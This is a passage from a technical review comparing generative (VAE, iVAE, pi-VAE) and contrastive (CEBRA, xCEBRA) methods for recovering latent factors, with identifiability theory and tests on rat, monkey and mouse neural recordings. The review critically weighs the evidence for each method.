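| Wall | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Table top | 500 | 250 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Warning light | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Encoding the wall improves the VAE's objective more than a thousand times as much as encoding the light does, even if the user only cares about the light. A model with only two coordinates would use them for the wall and the table top. Raising β has a similar effect, because a linear VAE uses a coordinate for a direction only if the data's variance along it exceeds β times the assumed noise variance. The light's variance is five times the noise variance, so the model stops encoding the light once β reaches 5. It would still encode the table top at β = 150.

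The last two columns use the limit −½ log(1 − ρ²) from the discussion of slow factors, where ρ is the correlation between the factor's readings in the anchor and the positive. For the light, each reading averages four noisy pixels, and ρ is 0.8. When the pairs share all three factors, the gain from encoding a factor grows only logarithmically with its size, and the wall's advantage shrinks to a factor of about seven. If the wall and the table top vary freely within pairs, encoding them brings no gain.

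However, encoding any visible factor reduces a reconstruction loss at least slightly, which is why a model trained to reconstruct images could keep the dot in its representation of Sobal and colleagues' videos.

In a related comparison, *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives exact solutions for two linear networks. The reconstruction network restores a sample from an altered copy. The joint-embedding network, a simplified relative of contrastive methods, gives two altered copies of a sample similar embeddings while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated. When the alterations add independent noise, the reconstruction network keeps the directions with the largest g/√(g + θ), and the joint-embedding network keeps those with the largest g/(g + θ), where g is the variance of the data along a direction and θ is the variance of the noise along it.

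Suppose a useful direction with g = 1 and θ = 0.1 competes with an irrelevant direction for a single coordinate. The table shows how large the irrelevant direction's alteration variance must be for the useful direction to get the coordinate.

| Variance of the irrelevant direction | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 10,900 | above 10 |
| 0.01 | none needed | above 0.001 |

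This agrees with their general finding that large irrelevant features favour joint embedding and small ones favour reconstruction. If the alterations miss the irrelevant features, more data does not solve the problem for either method, although it does for supervised learning. In their tests on severely corrupted images, the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL lost much less accuracy than MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image.

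### Separating factors without labels

Many researchers hoped that a VAE with the right penalty would *disentangle* the factors, so that each coordinate followed one factor. This sometimes happens because the usual encoder outputs a separate variance for each coordinate and cannot express correlated uncertainty. In the photograph example, the best variance is 1/(1 + m), which is 0.0003 for the wall and 0.2 for the light. Rotating the two coordinates into mixtures would make their uncertainties correlated, so the unmixed axes score better on the objective. Unequal contributions determine the axes here much as unequal variation does in AnInfoNCE. But the axes follow the directions of largest pixel variance, which need not be the true factors, and they are arbitrary for factors that contribute equally.

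The theorem by Locatello and colleagues rules out a general guarantee, but they also tested whether the penalties help in practice. They trained six VAE variants, each with a different penalty, at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed.

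Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not identify the good models. Locatello and colleagues also selected settings by their score on one data set and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. With a new seed but the same data set and score, the selected settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score also differed. They found no reliable sign that higher scores made later learning from few examples more efficient, but they caution that their models did not disentangle reliably.

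*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this work, adds that the scores sometimes disagree on which models are disentangled. Since then, most progress has come from adding information or restricting the generating process. Generative models can also use auxiliary variables.

### Putting the auxiliary variable into the prior

Khemakhem and colleagues replace the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|c), where c is the auxiliary variable, and call the model iVAE, for identifiable VAE. A small network or a lookup table outputs the mean and variance of each factor for every value of c, and the rest of the objective stays the same. In the earlier example of two segments with swapped variances, a model with rotated factors would no longer fit, because no prior with independent factors matches them in either segment.

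Their theorem covers observations of the form x = f(z) + ε, where f never maps two settings of the factors to the same output and the noise ε does not depend on z. For each c, the data distribution is the distribution of f(z) blurred by the noise. A Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication, so the noise can be divided out if its transform is almost never zero. Two models that fit equally well for every c therefore have the same noise-free distributions. Comparing these distributions across values of c gives a set of linear equations, much as in the proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues. If both the mean and the variance of each factor change with c, n factors again need 2n + 1 values of c, and the model recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

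Unlike the classifier, iVAE can have fewer factors than observed variables, and it can generate new data for a chosen c. But its proof also needs conditions that are rarely met in practice. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can express the exact distribution of z given x, unlimited data, and training that finds the global optimum. The usual Gaussian encoder generally can't express that exact distribution when f is nonlinear.

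Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five artificial factors in 40 segments of 1,000 samples. It reached an MCC above 0.95, only slightly better than time-contrastive learning, while an ordinary VAE and two variants with disentangling penalties failed. The gap between iVAE and time-contrastive learning widened on data they built so that the mean of one observed variable shifted strongly between segments. A classifier could identify the segment from that variable alone, so time-contrastive learning reached high accuracy without separating the factors. Once a classifier is nearly always right, learning the exact densities hardly lowers its loss. iVAE avoided this failure because it also had to fit the other observed variables.

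### Spike counts and the choice of noise

Training with a likelihood requires specifying the noise. A neuron that averages four spikes per window has a spike-count variance of about 4 if its firing follows a Poisson distribution. By the threshold rule above, a decoder that assumes a variance of 1 for every neuron would use a latent coordinate for that neuron's random firing. It would also miss real changes in quiet neurons.

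*Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020) therefore combines a label-dependent prior with Poisson noise. Zhou and Wei compared pi-VAE with a VAE that differed mainly in lacking the label prior, and with tuning curves, the traditional model of each neuron's average response to the label. They used recordings of 120 neurons in a rat on the 1.6-metre track and 192 neurons in a monkey reaching in eight directions.

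| Recording | Measure on held-out data | pi-VAE | Plain VAE | Tuning curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Log-likelihood | −17.7 | −17.9 | −18.2 |
| Rat | Median position error | 12 cm | not given | 15 cm |
| Monkey | Log-likelihood | −123.0 | −123.4 | −127.6 |
| Monkey | Accuracy for direction | 61% | not given | 47% |

pi-VAE and the plain VAE fit the data almost equally well, yet their latent spaces looked very different. For the rat, pi-VAE placed the two running directions in separate, roughly parallel bands along which nearby positions stayed close. The plain VAE produced a tangle that did not follow distance on the track. This is what one would expect if the fit alone does not determine the layout.

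The orderly position axis is weak evidence about the brain, because pi-VAE received the position during training and a smooth network computed the prior from it. Two other observations are more informative. One coordinate of the rat's latent space oscillated at about 10 hertz, matching a rhythm in a separate electrical signal from the same brain area, although the model had no label for that rhythm. The monkey's reach directions were labelled only as eight unordered categories, yet their latent positions resembled the layout of the reaches. The supervised contrastive loss would have pushed eight equally common categories towards equal distances from one another. A decoder that has to reproduce the spike counts can keep similar directions close together, because they involve similar activity.

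pi-VAE's guarantee has a gap. To prove it, Zhou and Wei reduce every count to zero or not zero and rely on a theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues for such binary data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew the claim, so pi-VAE's argument no longer holds as written. Simulations by both groups still suggest that recovery from discrete data is possible.

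### Labels that the factors produce

iVAE and pi-VAE assume that the factors are independent once the label is known. This fits a label such as the experimental condition, which influences the factors. It fits less well when a person labels a picture by its content, since a label computed from the data usually breaks this condition.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) study this second case in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*. In their model, independent non-Gaussian factors z produce several labels, each a weighted sum of the factors plus noise. A network predicts the labels from a linear readout of its last layer. If there are as many labels as factors and the weight matrix is invertible, the best predictor's last layer must be a linear mixture of the factors, and linear ICA can recover them exactly, up to order and scale. In practice, they trained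 an ordinary predictor, without negatives or a decoder, and then applied linear ICA. This largely worked even with fewer labels than factors.

### Different training methods, the same kind of score

Many models that predict data and many contrastive models compute probabilities in the same way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the shared form as

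$$p(y|x,S)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Here S is a set of candidates that includes the right answer y. For a classifier, S contains the class labels. For a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text and S contains every next token (a word or part of one). For InfoNCE, the contrastive method of van den Oord and colleagues, S contains the positive and the negatives. During training, the score f(x)·g(y) approaches log p(y|x) in a language model and log p(y|x) − log p(y) in InfoNCE, each up to a term that depends only on x.

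Suppose two models with M coordinates assign the same probabilities everywhere. For any two candidates a and b, dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

$$\bigl(g_1(a)-g_1(b)\bigr)\cdot f_1(x)=\bigl(g_2(a)-g_2(b)\bigr)\cdot f_2(x).$$

M pairs of candidates give M such equations. If the differences are linearly independent in both models, the equations imply f₁(x) = A f₂(x), with the same matrix A for every x. A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes, and a language model with tens of thousands of tokens has more than enough.

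This theorem is about agreement between models, not recovery of the true factors. In experiments, the agreement was incomplete but followed the prediction. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive encoders on CIFAR-10 and found that the linear similarity within pairs rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the last layers, which the theorem covers, were more similar than earlier ones. The four models had different widths and surely predicted somewhat different probabilities, so they met the theorem's conditions only loosely. What shapes a language model's representations take is a separate empirical question.

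### The two families compared

*Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) sorts methods by the information their training objectives keep or discard. Reconstruction keeps fine detail whether or not it matters for the future, while prediction among candidates may discard whatever does not help the prediction. The table lists the other differences that matter when choosing a method.

| | Contrastive training with time or labels | VAE with a fixed prior | VAE with a label-dependent prior |
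|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A rule for drawing pairs | A noise model | A noise model and an auxiliary variable |
| What it keeps | Factors that set positives apart from negatives | Factors that explain much of the data's variance | The same, with axes that the variable can fix |
| What it tends to drop | Factors that vary freely within pairs | Factors that affect few measurements | Factors that affect few measurements |
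| Best guarantee | A linear map, or order and scale, if the loss matches the pairs | None for a general decoder | Order and a separate reshaping of each factor, for continuous data |
| New data | Only with a separate decoder | Yes | Yes, also for a chosen label |
| Cost of a wrong assumption | Lost or bent factors, or a nuisance in their place | Noise encoded as a factor, or small factors missed | The same, and the guarantee no longer applies |

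A likelihood-based model is harder to transfer between types of data because its noise model has to suit the data. Zhou and Wei note that pi-VAE would need a different noise model for calcium imaging, which records fluorescence instead of spikes. A contrastive encoder could take fluorescence as input without a noise model. But likelihoods on held-out data can be used to compare models, whereas InfoNCE values are comparable only when the pairing rule and the number of negatives stay the same.

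### Combining the two

One can add a contrastive term to an autoencoder's loss, but its weight is hard to set. In the photograph example, suppose the model has a single coordinate and positive pairs share only the warning light. Encoding the wall improves the VAE objective by 1,496, while encoding the light improves it by 1.2 and the contrastive term by 0.5. The contrastive term would need a weight of about 2,900 before the model used the coordinate to encode the light. Giving each loss its own coordinates avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they placed an autoencoder's embedding beside a contrastive one.

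Another option is to train the generative model first and then keep it fixed. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise from a random pattern in small steps. Running the steps in reverse, called inversion, turns an image into a pattern from which the model can regenerate it almost exactly. In *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment*, Sandilya, Perez and colleagues (2025) train a contrastive encoder on these patterns, with time, stimulation settings or facial movements as the auxiliary variable. A 256 × 256 colour frame contains 196,608 numbers, its pattern contains 4,096, and its embedding can have fewer than ten.

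Sandilya and colleagues turn an edited embedding back into an image by finding the nearest training embeddings, taking a weighted average of their patterns and running the diffusion model on the result. On simulated fluid flows, this reconstructed frames more accurately than a linear baseline, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35.7 decibels against 28.3. The patterns preserve the detail, so the small embedding does not have to. But the method averages only training examples, so it probably cannot produce states far from any it has stored.

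Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, examine whether this approach recovers the variables that drive a video. Their theorem extends the guarantees of time-contrastive learning and of Hyvärinen and colleagues' classifier to a frozen diffusion model, provided that different states always produce different diffusion patterns. They tested both methods, as well as CEBRA and iVAE, on simulated videos of falling objects (6 true state variables), a robot arm (25) and a small two-legged robot (6). The F1 score measures how well the recovered links show which variables influence which at the next step, where 1 is perfect.

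| Videos | Method | MCC | R² | F1 for the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | CEBRA | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Falling objects | Time-contrastive | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falling objects | iVAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm | CEBRA | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Robot arm | Time-contrastive | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | iVAE | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Two-legged robot | CEBRA | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
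| Two-legged robot | Time-contrastive | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Two-legged robot | iVAE | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Hyvärinen and colleagues' classifier scored about the same as time-contrastive learning. The R² comes from a nonlinear regression, so a value of 1 shows that the embedding contains the state but not that its layout is linear. Under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees that individual coordinates match individual variables, but an MCC between 0.6 and 0.7 means that they do not. The generative iVAE closely matched the contrastive methods throughout, except for CEBRA, which did worse. Sandilya and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover CEBRA's InfoNCE loss.

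The videos also may not meet the theorem's conditions. The state variables include speed, but the method encodes one frame at a time, and a single frame shows an object's position, not its speed. The near-perfect R² therefore probably depends on some other source of information about speed. The auxiliary variables for the falling objects were gravity and elapsed time, which determine the speed of an object that starts at rest.

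The link scores also benefit from outside information. Sandilya and colleagues first aligned the embeddings with the true state variables, and they gave every method the correct number of links for each variable.

Sandilya and colleagues also tested how well the time-contrastive embedding predicted the two-legged robot's response to changed commands. After one second of a stronger forward command, forward velocity in the simulator had risen by 0.046, while the model predicted a rise of 0.028. For a backward command, the change was −0.013 and the prediction −0.004. The model predicted the right direction both times but underestimated the size of the change. A model trained on the true state was more accurate for both commands, so part of the error came from the representation. The researchers state that their guarantees assume unlimited data and an informative auxiliary variable. They tested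 commands only in simulation and without feedback, and leave partially observed and real systems to future work.

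## Tests on recordings of brain activity

The true factors behind brain activity are unknown, so researchers test embeddings indirectly. They measure how well an embedding predicts behaviour on new trials, and check whether embeddings from different animals have the same layout and whether that layout has the shape the task suggests. The CEBRA paper reports all three checks, after a first test on simulated neurons.

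### Artificial neurons

For the artificial data, Schneider and colleagues used a test that Zhou and Wei had built for pi-VAE. The simulation draws a label c uniformly between 0 and 2π, then two factors from a Gaussian with mean (c, 2 sin c). A random network turns the factors into firing rates for 100 neurons, and Poisson noise turns the rates into spike counts. Each method is scored by the R² for the two true factors, over 100 runs.

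CEBRA, trained with the label, scored significantly higher than pi-VAE, autoLFADS, t-SNE and UMAP. AutoLFADS is a recurrent generative model of spike trains that tunes its own settings, and t-SNE and UMAP map data to two dimensions while keeping neighbours close. Only the comparison with pi-VAE is like for like, because the other three methods get no label. AutoLFADS also models patterns over time, which these independent samples do not have. The result against pi-VAE is stronger evidence for CEBRA, because the data come from exactly the kind of process that pi-VAE assumes. CEBRA also scored higher under three other kinds of noise, and its scores varied less between runs.

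The label determines most of the variance in this test. An embedding that followed only the curve (c, 2 sin c) and ignored all other variation in the factors would have an R² of about 0.90. Only the part of a score above that level reflects variation the label does not contain.

### Rats on a track

The four rats have different neurons, so their recordings can't be compared neuron by neuron. Schneider and colleagues instead divided the track into 100 bins for each running direction, averaged each rat's embeddings within every bin, and regressed one rat's averages on another's. CEBRA trained on position and direction gave significantly higher agreement between rats than autoLFADS or pi-VAE, which the researchers had improved by letting it take in ten windows at once, as CEBRA does. Training one CEBRA model on all four rats raised agreement further without making position harder to decode.

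To decode position, they found the training windows with the most similar embeddings and averaged the rat's positions in them. On held-out trials, the median error was about 5 cm. Zhou and Wei had reported 12 cm for pi-VAE, and the error was 11 cm with the improved version.

These figures come from the rat with the most recorded neurons, 120. At one point in training, this rat's error was 7 cm, while the average across all four rats was 14 cm. Schmidt and colleagues later reported errors of 11 to 12 cm for two of the other rats. The 5 cm error is therefore closer to the best case than to the typical one.

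A trained model also adapts quickly to a new animal. When a model trained on three rats was adjusted to a fourth, a single step reduced its position error by 10 cm, and a hundred steps took about 0.65 seconds. That speed would matter for a brain–machine interface that has to work soon after someone connects it.

To test the shape of the embedding, Schneider and colleagues used a method from topology called persistent cohomology:

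1. Pick 1,000 embedded points at random and place a small ball around each.
2. Let the balls grow, and record when separate pieces merge and when loops and hollows appear and fill in.
3. Keep the features that survive longest. The threshold is the longest survival time found in 500 embeddings trained on shuffled labels.
4. Count the remaining pieces, loops and hollows. These counts are the Betti numbers.

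A ring has 1 connected piece, 1 loop and 0 enclosed cavities, while the surface of a sphere has 1, 0 and 1. The rat embeddings had the counts of a ring in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions, while the shuffled embedding had those of a sphere. Schneider and colleagues then gave each point an angle around the loop, and the angle followed the rat's position and direction.

Betti numbers do not depend on distances, so a ring with half the track squeezed into a tenth of its circumference would have the same Betti numbers as an evenly spaced one. The test therefore supports the claim that the embedding is one closed loop, but it does not show whether track positions are evenly spaced around that loop.

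### A monkey's reaches

The second data set comes from area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and limb-position signals. In half the trials, a monkey moved a handle from the centre towards one of eight targets. In the other half, a sudden push of 2 newtons moved its arm in one of the same eight directions.

Schneider and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional CEBRA model on the hand's position and reconstructed the hand's path on 26 held-out trials.

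| Method | R² for the hand's path |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on all neurons | 74% |
| Improved pi-VAE, 16 dimensions | 82% |
| CEBRA, 16 dimensions | 88% |

The monkey embeddings also differed between active and passive movements, even though hand position was the only label. Active reaches had a clear start and stop in the embedding, while passive movements formed a continuous path. A decoder could readily tell the two trial types apart from embeddings with eight or more dimensions, but it was less successful at identifying the direction of movement. The position label may reflect some of the difference between trial types, because the hand may move differently when something pushes it.

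On a separate monkey benchmark, CEBRA had the best score at the time for decoding hand velocity. Schneider and colleagues got this score by training 48 models with different temperatures, time intervals and network sizes, selecting 45 by validation score, and averaging the aligned embeddings. The temperatures were between 0.0001 and 0.004, far below CEBRA's default of 1.

### Videos from mouse visual cortex

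In recordings from the Allen Institute, mice watched the same 30-second black-and-white film ten times. The researchers recorded some mice with electrode probes in the visual cortex and others with calcium imaging. The label for each of the 900 frames was a list of 768 numbers from DINO, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained.

Schneider and colleagues trained on the first eight showings, used the ninth to choose settings, and tested on the tenth. CEBRA identified the frame from the probe recordings with more than 95% accuracy. Answers within one second of the true frame counted as correct, so guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. CEBRA also beat a nearest-neighbour decoder and a naive Bayes decoder that worked directly on the neural activity.

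The decoder picks one of 900 known frames from a film that the mice had already watched nine times, so it could not produce a picture that was not in the film. The result is therefore not a reconstruction of what a mouse sees.

Shuffling the DINO features led to poor decoding, and Schneider and colleagues take this as evidence that the features alone did not drive the result. But they used the same shuffled order for every showing, so each frame kept its own distinctive label. The shuffle destroyed the gradual change in features from one frame to the next. CEBRA's rule for continuous labels relies on those changes being small, and after the shuffle they are as large as the gaps between unrelated frames. The control seems to have broken the pairing rule more than the link between label and activity.

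Among the brain areas compared, decoding worked best from the primary visual cortex (V1). Within V1, it worked better from layers 2/3 and 5/6 than from layer 4, which receives most of the direct input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. Embeddings of calcium and probe recordings agreed more closely as the number of neurons grew, and more closely still after joint training. Embeddings from two separate sets of V1 neurons still agreed better with each other than V1 embeddings did with those from other areas, so joint training had not erased the differences between areas.

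### Which neurons carry which factor

An embedding combines all the recorded neurons, but neuroscientists often want to know which neurons respond to position and which respond to other factors. In their 2025 paper, Schneider and colleagues propose xCEBRA for this purpose. It produces an *attribution map*, a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each factor, in which an entry should be zero if the factor has no effect on the neuron.

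The encoder's Jacobian matrix, J_f, measures how much each coordinate of the embedding changes when a neuron's activity changes. These slopes can mislead about which neurons respond to a variable, because an encoder may use a neuron only to cancel out a disturbance. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond only to alertness, and neuron 3 responds to the sum of alertness and position. An encoder can find the position by subtracting the average of neurons 1 and 2 from neuron 3. Its slope for each of neurons 1 and 2 is −0.5, although neither responds to position.

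What the map should contain is the Jacobian of the generating process, J_g, which describes how the factors change the neurons. If the encoder recovers the factors, then f(g(z)) = Bz, where the matrix B mixes coordinates only within each group of factors. Differentiating gives

$$J_f\,J_g = B.$$

With more neurons than factors, many encoders satisfy this equation. xCEBRA adds λ‖J_f‖² to the contrastive loss, where ‖J_f‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. Among encoders that recover the factors equally well, this penalty favours the one with the smallest slopes. For that encoder, the pseudo-inverse of J_f (the generalisation of a matrix inverse to non-square matrices) is J_f⁺ = J_g B⁻¹. Multiplying by B⁻¹ preserves the zeros between groups, so J_f⁺ has the same zeros between groups as J_g.

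The three-neuron example gives the following maps.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slopes of the position coordinate | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Inverse, encoder with position only | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inverse, encoder with both factors | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True effect of alertness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse, both factors, smallest slopes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
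| Inverse, both factors, neuron 2 ignored | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Inverting helps only if the encoder also recovers alertness, which nobody measured. xCEBRA therefore uses CEBRA's hybrid mode, in which the time-only dimensions can encode alertness. The penalty is needed because an encoder can recover both factors perfectly and still produce a map that misses neuron 2, as in the last row, where the encoder computes alertness from neuron 1 alone. That encoder's squared slopes add up to 3, so the penalty favors the encoder that averages the two neurons, whose squared slopes add up to 2.

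During training, λ starts at zero. Once the contrastive loss is clearly below chance, λ rises as far as possible without making that loss worse. The proof assumes unlimited data and a fully trained encoder.

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with the same structure as the example. One group of factors drove all 50 neurons, and the other drove only 25. They used ten data sets of 100,000 samples for each total number of factors from four to nine. The score is the auROC, the same measure as the AUC in the brain-scan tests. Here it measures how well the method ranks truly connected pairs of neuron and factor above unconnected ones.

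The last column of the table gives the best result from three standard alternatives. Feature ablation blanks out neurons and measures how the output changes, Shapley values average a neuron's effect over many combinations of neurons, and integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a reference input.

| Training | Penalty | Slopes | Inverted slopes | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
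| Predicting the label directly | No | 79.2 | 76.9 | 83.1 |
| Predicting the label directly | Yes | 93.0 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| Contrastive, label only | No | 80.6 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Contrastive, label only | Yes | 86.7 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| Contrastive, label and time | No | 79.2 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| Contrastive, label and time | Yes | 88.0 | **98.2** | 86.9 |

Inverting the slopes makes a clear difference only in the two rows with label and time, as the example suggests. The penalty also helps outside xCEBRA, raising an ordinary label-predicting network from 79.2 to 93.0. Compared fairly, the full method leads by about five points, rather than the fifteen or so by which it beats baselines without the penalty. The full method also scored 99.2 at mapping the effect of an unmeasured factor, which an ordinary network cannot do.

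The next test used 400 simulated cells of the kinds found in navigating rats: place cells and grid cells, which respond to position, as well as head-direction cells and speed cells. xCEBRA separated the cells that encode position from the others with an auROC of 99.9. Several simpler combinations scored 100, including a label-predicting network with the penalty and plain slopes, so this test was too easy to distinguish the methods.

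The only test on real neurons used 128 cells from rats exploring an open arena, with the rat's position as the label. Decoding position from the embedding gave an R² of 98.2% on held-out data. Schneider and colleagues plotted each cell's attribution to position against its grid score, which measures how closely its firing forms a hexagonal pattern across the arena, and the cell types formed separate groups. They give no auROC because the true connections are unknown. The grid score is computed from firing at different positions, so the agreement suggests that xCEBRA finds cells tied to position, which simpler statistics also find. The experiment does not test the distinctive claim made for xCEBRA, that it avoids giving high attribution to neurons the encoder uses only to cancel something out.

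### The circularity objection

The rats' track appears clearly in CEBRA's embeddings, but CEBRA used the rats' positions to choose the pairs. As with the line and ring derived earlier, this pairing rule will lay out the track in order whenever the spike counts reveal the position.

Schneider and colleagues found that pi-VAE's embeddings changed considerably without labels, and inferred that the label strongly shapes pi-VAE's layout. They attribute CEBRA's accurate decoding to the user's control over the label and the distribution of positives, which makes it trivial to meet the conditions for recovering the label. On this account, a clean plot of the embedding shows only that the activity contains the label, which an ordinary decoder can also show.

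The CEBRA paper's first evidence that the method can't produce a readable map from just any label is a control with shuffled labels. The median error in decoding position was 44.7 cm with shuffled labels and 5.8 cm with the true ones. Random guesses on the 160 cm track would have a median error of 47 cm, so the shuffled encoder learned essentially nothing that carried over to new trials. However, shuffling also removes the label's smoothness. Neural activity drifts slowly, so a smooth label can match the drift by accident in a way that a shuffled label can't. Shifting the whole position record by several minutes would keep it smooth and make a stricter control.

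Shuffling also does not help to choose between two labels that are both related to the activity. Position with direction and position with velocity both gave the lowest loss, probably because the sign of the velocity indicates the direction.

Another way to test a label is to compare the loss with its chance level. A lower loss went with a lower decoding error across the labels tested, so the loss is a convenient way to screen labels. But these losses were measured on the training data, where a large network can memorise labels, and the lowest possible loss differs from label to label. Even after accounting for both problems, a loss better than chance only confirms that the label and the activity are related.

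The label-trained encoder and its decoder reached 5.8 cm on held-out trials after seeing only training trials, so the memorised labels that jgraving worried about cannot explain the result. The objection still stands, because an encoder can generalise perfectly and still get its layout from the pairing rule.

Training on time alone is the best test of whether the structure depends on position labels, because the loss uses no positions. The resulting embedding resembled the one trained on position, including its ring shape, and position was easier to decode from it than from autoLFADS, t-SNE, UMAP or principal components. The encoder, t-SNE and UMAP were all fitted to data that included the test windows, and only the decoder was fitted without them. This probably matters little, since the encoder was trained without positions.

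The ring is therefore good evidence that the hippocampal activity itself cycles as the rat runs back and forth. In a freer task, however, training on time alone might instead capture a slow nuisance factor, such as electrode drift.

Neither the replies nor any agreement between rats shows that distances in a label-trained embedding reflect distances in the brain's own code. Findings about structure not included in the labels, such as the monkey's active and passive movements, are more persuasive.

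### Comparisons by other groups

In *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data*, Hosseini and Shanechi (2025) compared CEBRA with their own method, SBIND, on images of whole brain regions. Two data sets show calcium signals across the surface of the mouse cortex. A third, from a monkey, uses ultrasound to track blood volume. SBIND is a recurrent network that takes the raw images as input and predicts both the behaviour and the next image. DPAD, an earlier method from the same laboratory, is also recurrent but does not treat images specially.

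For DPAD and CEBRA, the table shows each method's best results across different ways of preparing the images. The F1 score combines the share of events found with the share of detections that were correct.

| Recording | Measure | SBIND | DPAD | CEBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1 | Behaviour, squared error | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Mouse 2 | Behaviour, F1 score | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Monkey, 2 directions | Behaviour, accuracy | 73.0% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
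| Monkey, 8 directions | Behaviour, accuracy | 35.2% | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Mouse 1 | Brain images, squared error | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Monkey, 2 directions | Brain images, squared error | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.58 |

CEBRA falls furthest behind in predicting the brain images. Hosseini and Shanechi attribute this to its embeddings, which follow the behaviour and leave out the rest of the activity. This is expected with a contrastive loss, and CEBRA's developers did not design it to predict neural activity. But it means that an embedding trained with labels is a poor summary of a brain region's overall activity.

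CEBRA's poor results in decoding behaviour are more serious, because that is its purpose. On the two-direction task, it matched SBIND within the margin of error. With eight directions, it did no better than a standard linear classifier on principal components, which reached 28.1%.

Part of the gap seems to come from the encoder rather than the contrastive loss. When Hosseini and Shanechi replaced SBIND's image-processing layers with a plain network, its error on the first mouse data set rose to between 0.60 and 0.64, about the same as CEBRA's. On the second data set, the best plain version still beat CEBRA, 0.38 to 0.31. CEBRA accepts other encoders, so one built for images might narrow the gap.

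Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025) report a similar result in *BRAID* for electrode recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. Their method, also called BRAID, is a recurrent network that separates the brain's own dynamics from the effect of outside inputs, here the location of the target. It predicted both fingertip movement and neural activity better than CEBRA. They gave CEBRA the target locations as well, which makes the comparison fairer. They don't attribute CEBRA's lower scores to a specific cause, but they note that it uses only a short window of activity at a time and doesn't learn a rule for how activity evolves.

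They also ran CEBRA with its default settings. CEBRA's developers needed temperatures hundreds of times lower than the default for their best velocity decoding, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. Both comparisons come from Maryam Shanechi's laboratory at the University of Southern California and test the laboratory's own new methods, so together they count as one independent result.

Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues (2025) belong to neither laboratory, but they did not test CEBRA in *TRACE*. They explain that CEBRA does not apply to their problem of sorting neurons into types, because their embedding has a point for each neuron, whereas CEBRA's has a point for each moment in time.

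TRACE is still relevant to the circularity objection, because its pairs need no behavioural label. An experimenter shows the same stimulus many times. TRACE then randomly splits a neuron's responses into two halves and averages each half. The two averages form a positive pair, and averages from other neurons are the negatives. The halves differ only by trial-to-trial noise, which the encoder learns to ignore.

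In a simulation, two types of neuron differed only during the last 5 of 30 seconds, after noisy baseline activity. TRACE separated the types better than t-SNE, UMAP and two contrastive methods, CEED and TS2Vec, which do not use repeated trials in this way. Schmors and colleagues then applied TRACE to more than 70,000 nerve endings that carry signals from the retina to the midbrain of awake mice. Without cell-type labels, the encoder grouped the endings by whether they respond to light switching on, switching off, or both.

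## Moving through a space shaped by a contrastive loss

In the tests on brain recordings, every embedding came from real activity. In a traversal, a researcher instead moves a point through the space and observes the data or behaviour that each new position produces. This requires a starting point, a rule for choosing each step and a way to turn points into data.

The simplest rule is to keep adding the same vector. *PolyGandr* (2026) describes how to find one for a generative model by taking two groups of examples with opposite properties, such as short and long hair, and subtracting one group's average latent vector from the other's. A slider controls how much of the difference the user adds to a starting point.

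Using the same direction everywhere treats the space as flat. This works for positions on a track, which CEBRA's Gaussian sampling maps to a straight line, so the same vector always corresponds to the same number of centimetres. But the sampling maps headings to a ring, where a vector that follows the ring at one heading points straight out of it a quarter turn later.

### From a point back to data

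A contrastive encoder has no decoder. One can train a network to map embeddings back to samples, or look up the real samples whose embeddings lie nearest. Sandilya and colleagues, who embed the patterns from which a diffusion model regenerates video frames, use a lookup. For an edited embedding c, it returns the pattern

$$\hat z=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\lVert c-c_i\rVert+\epsilon},$$

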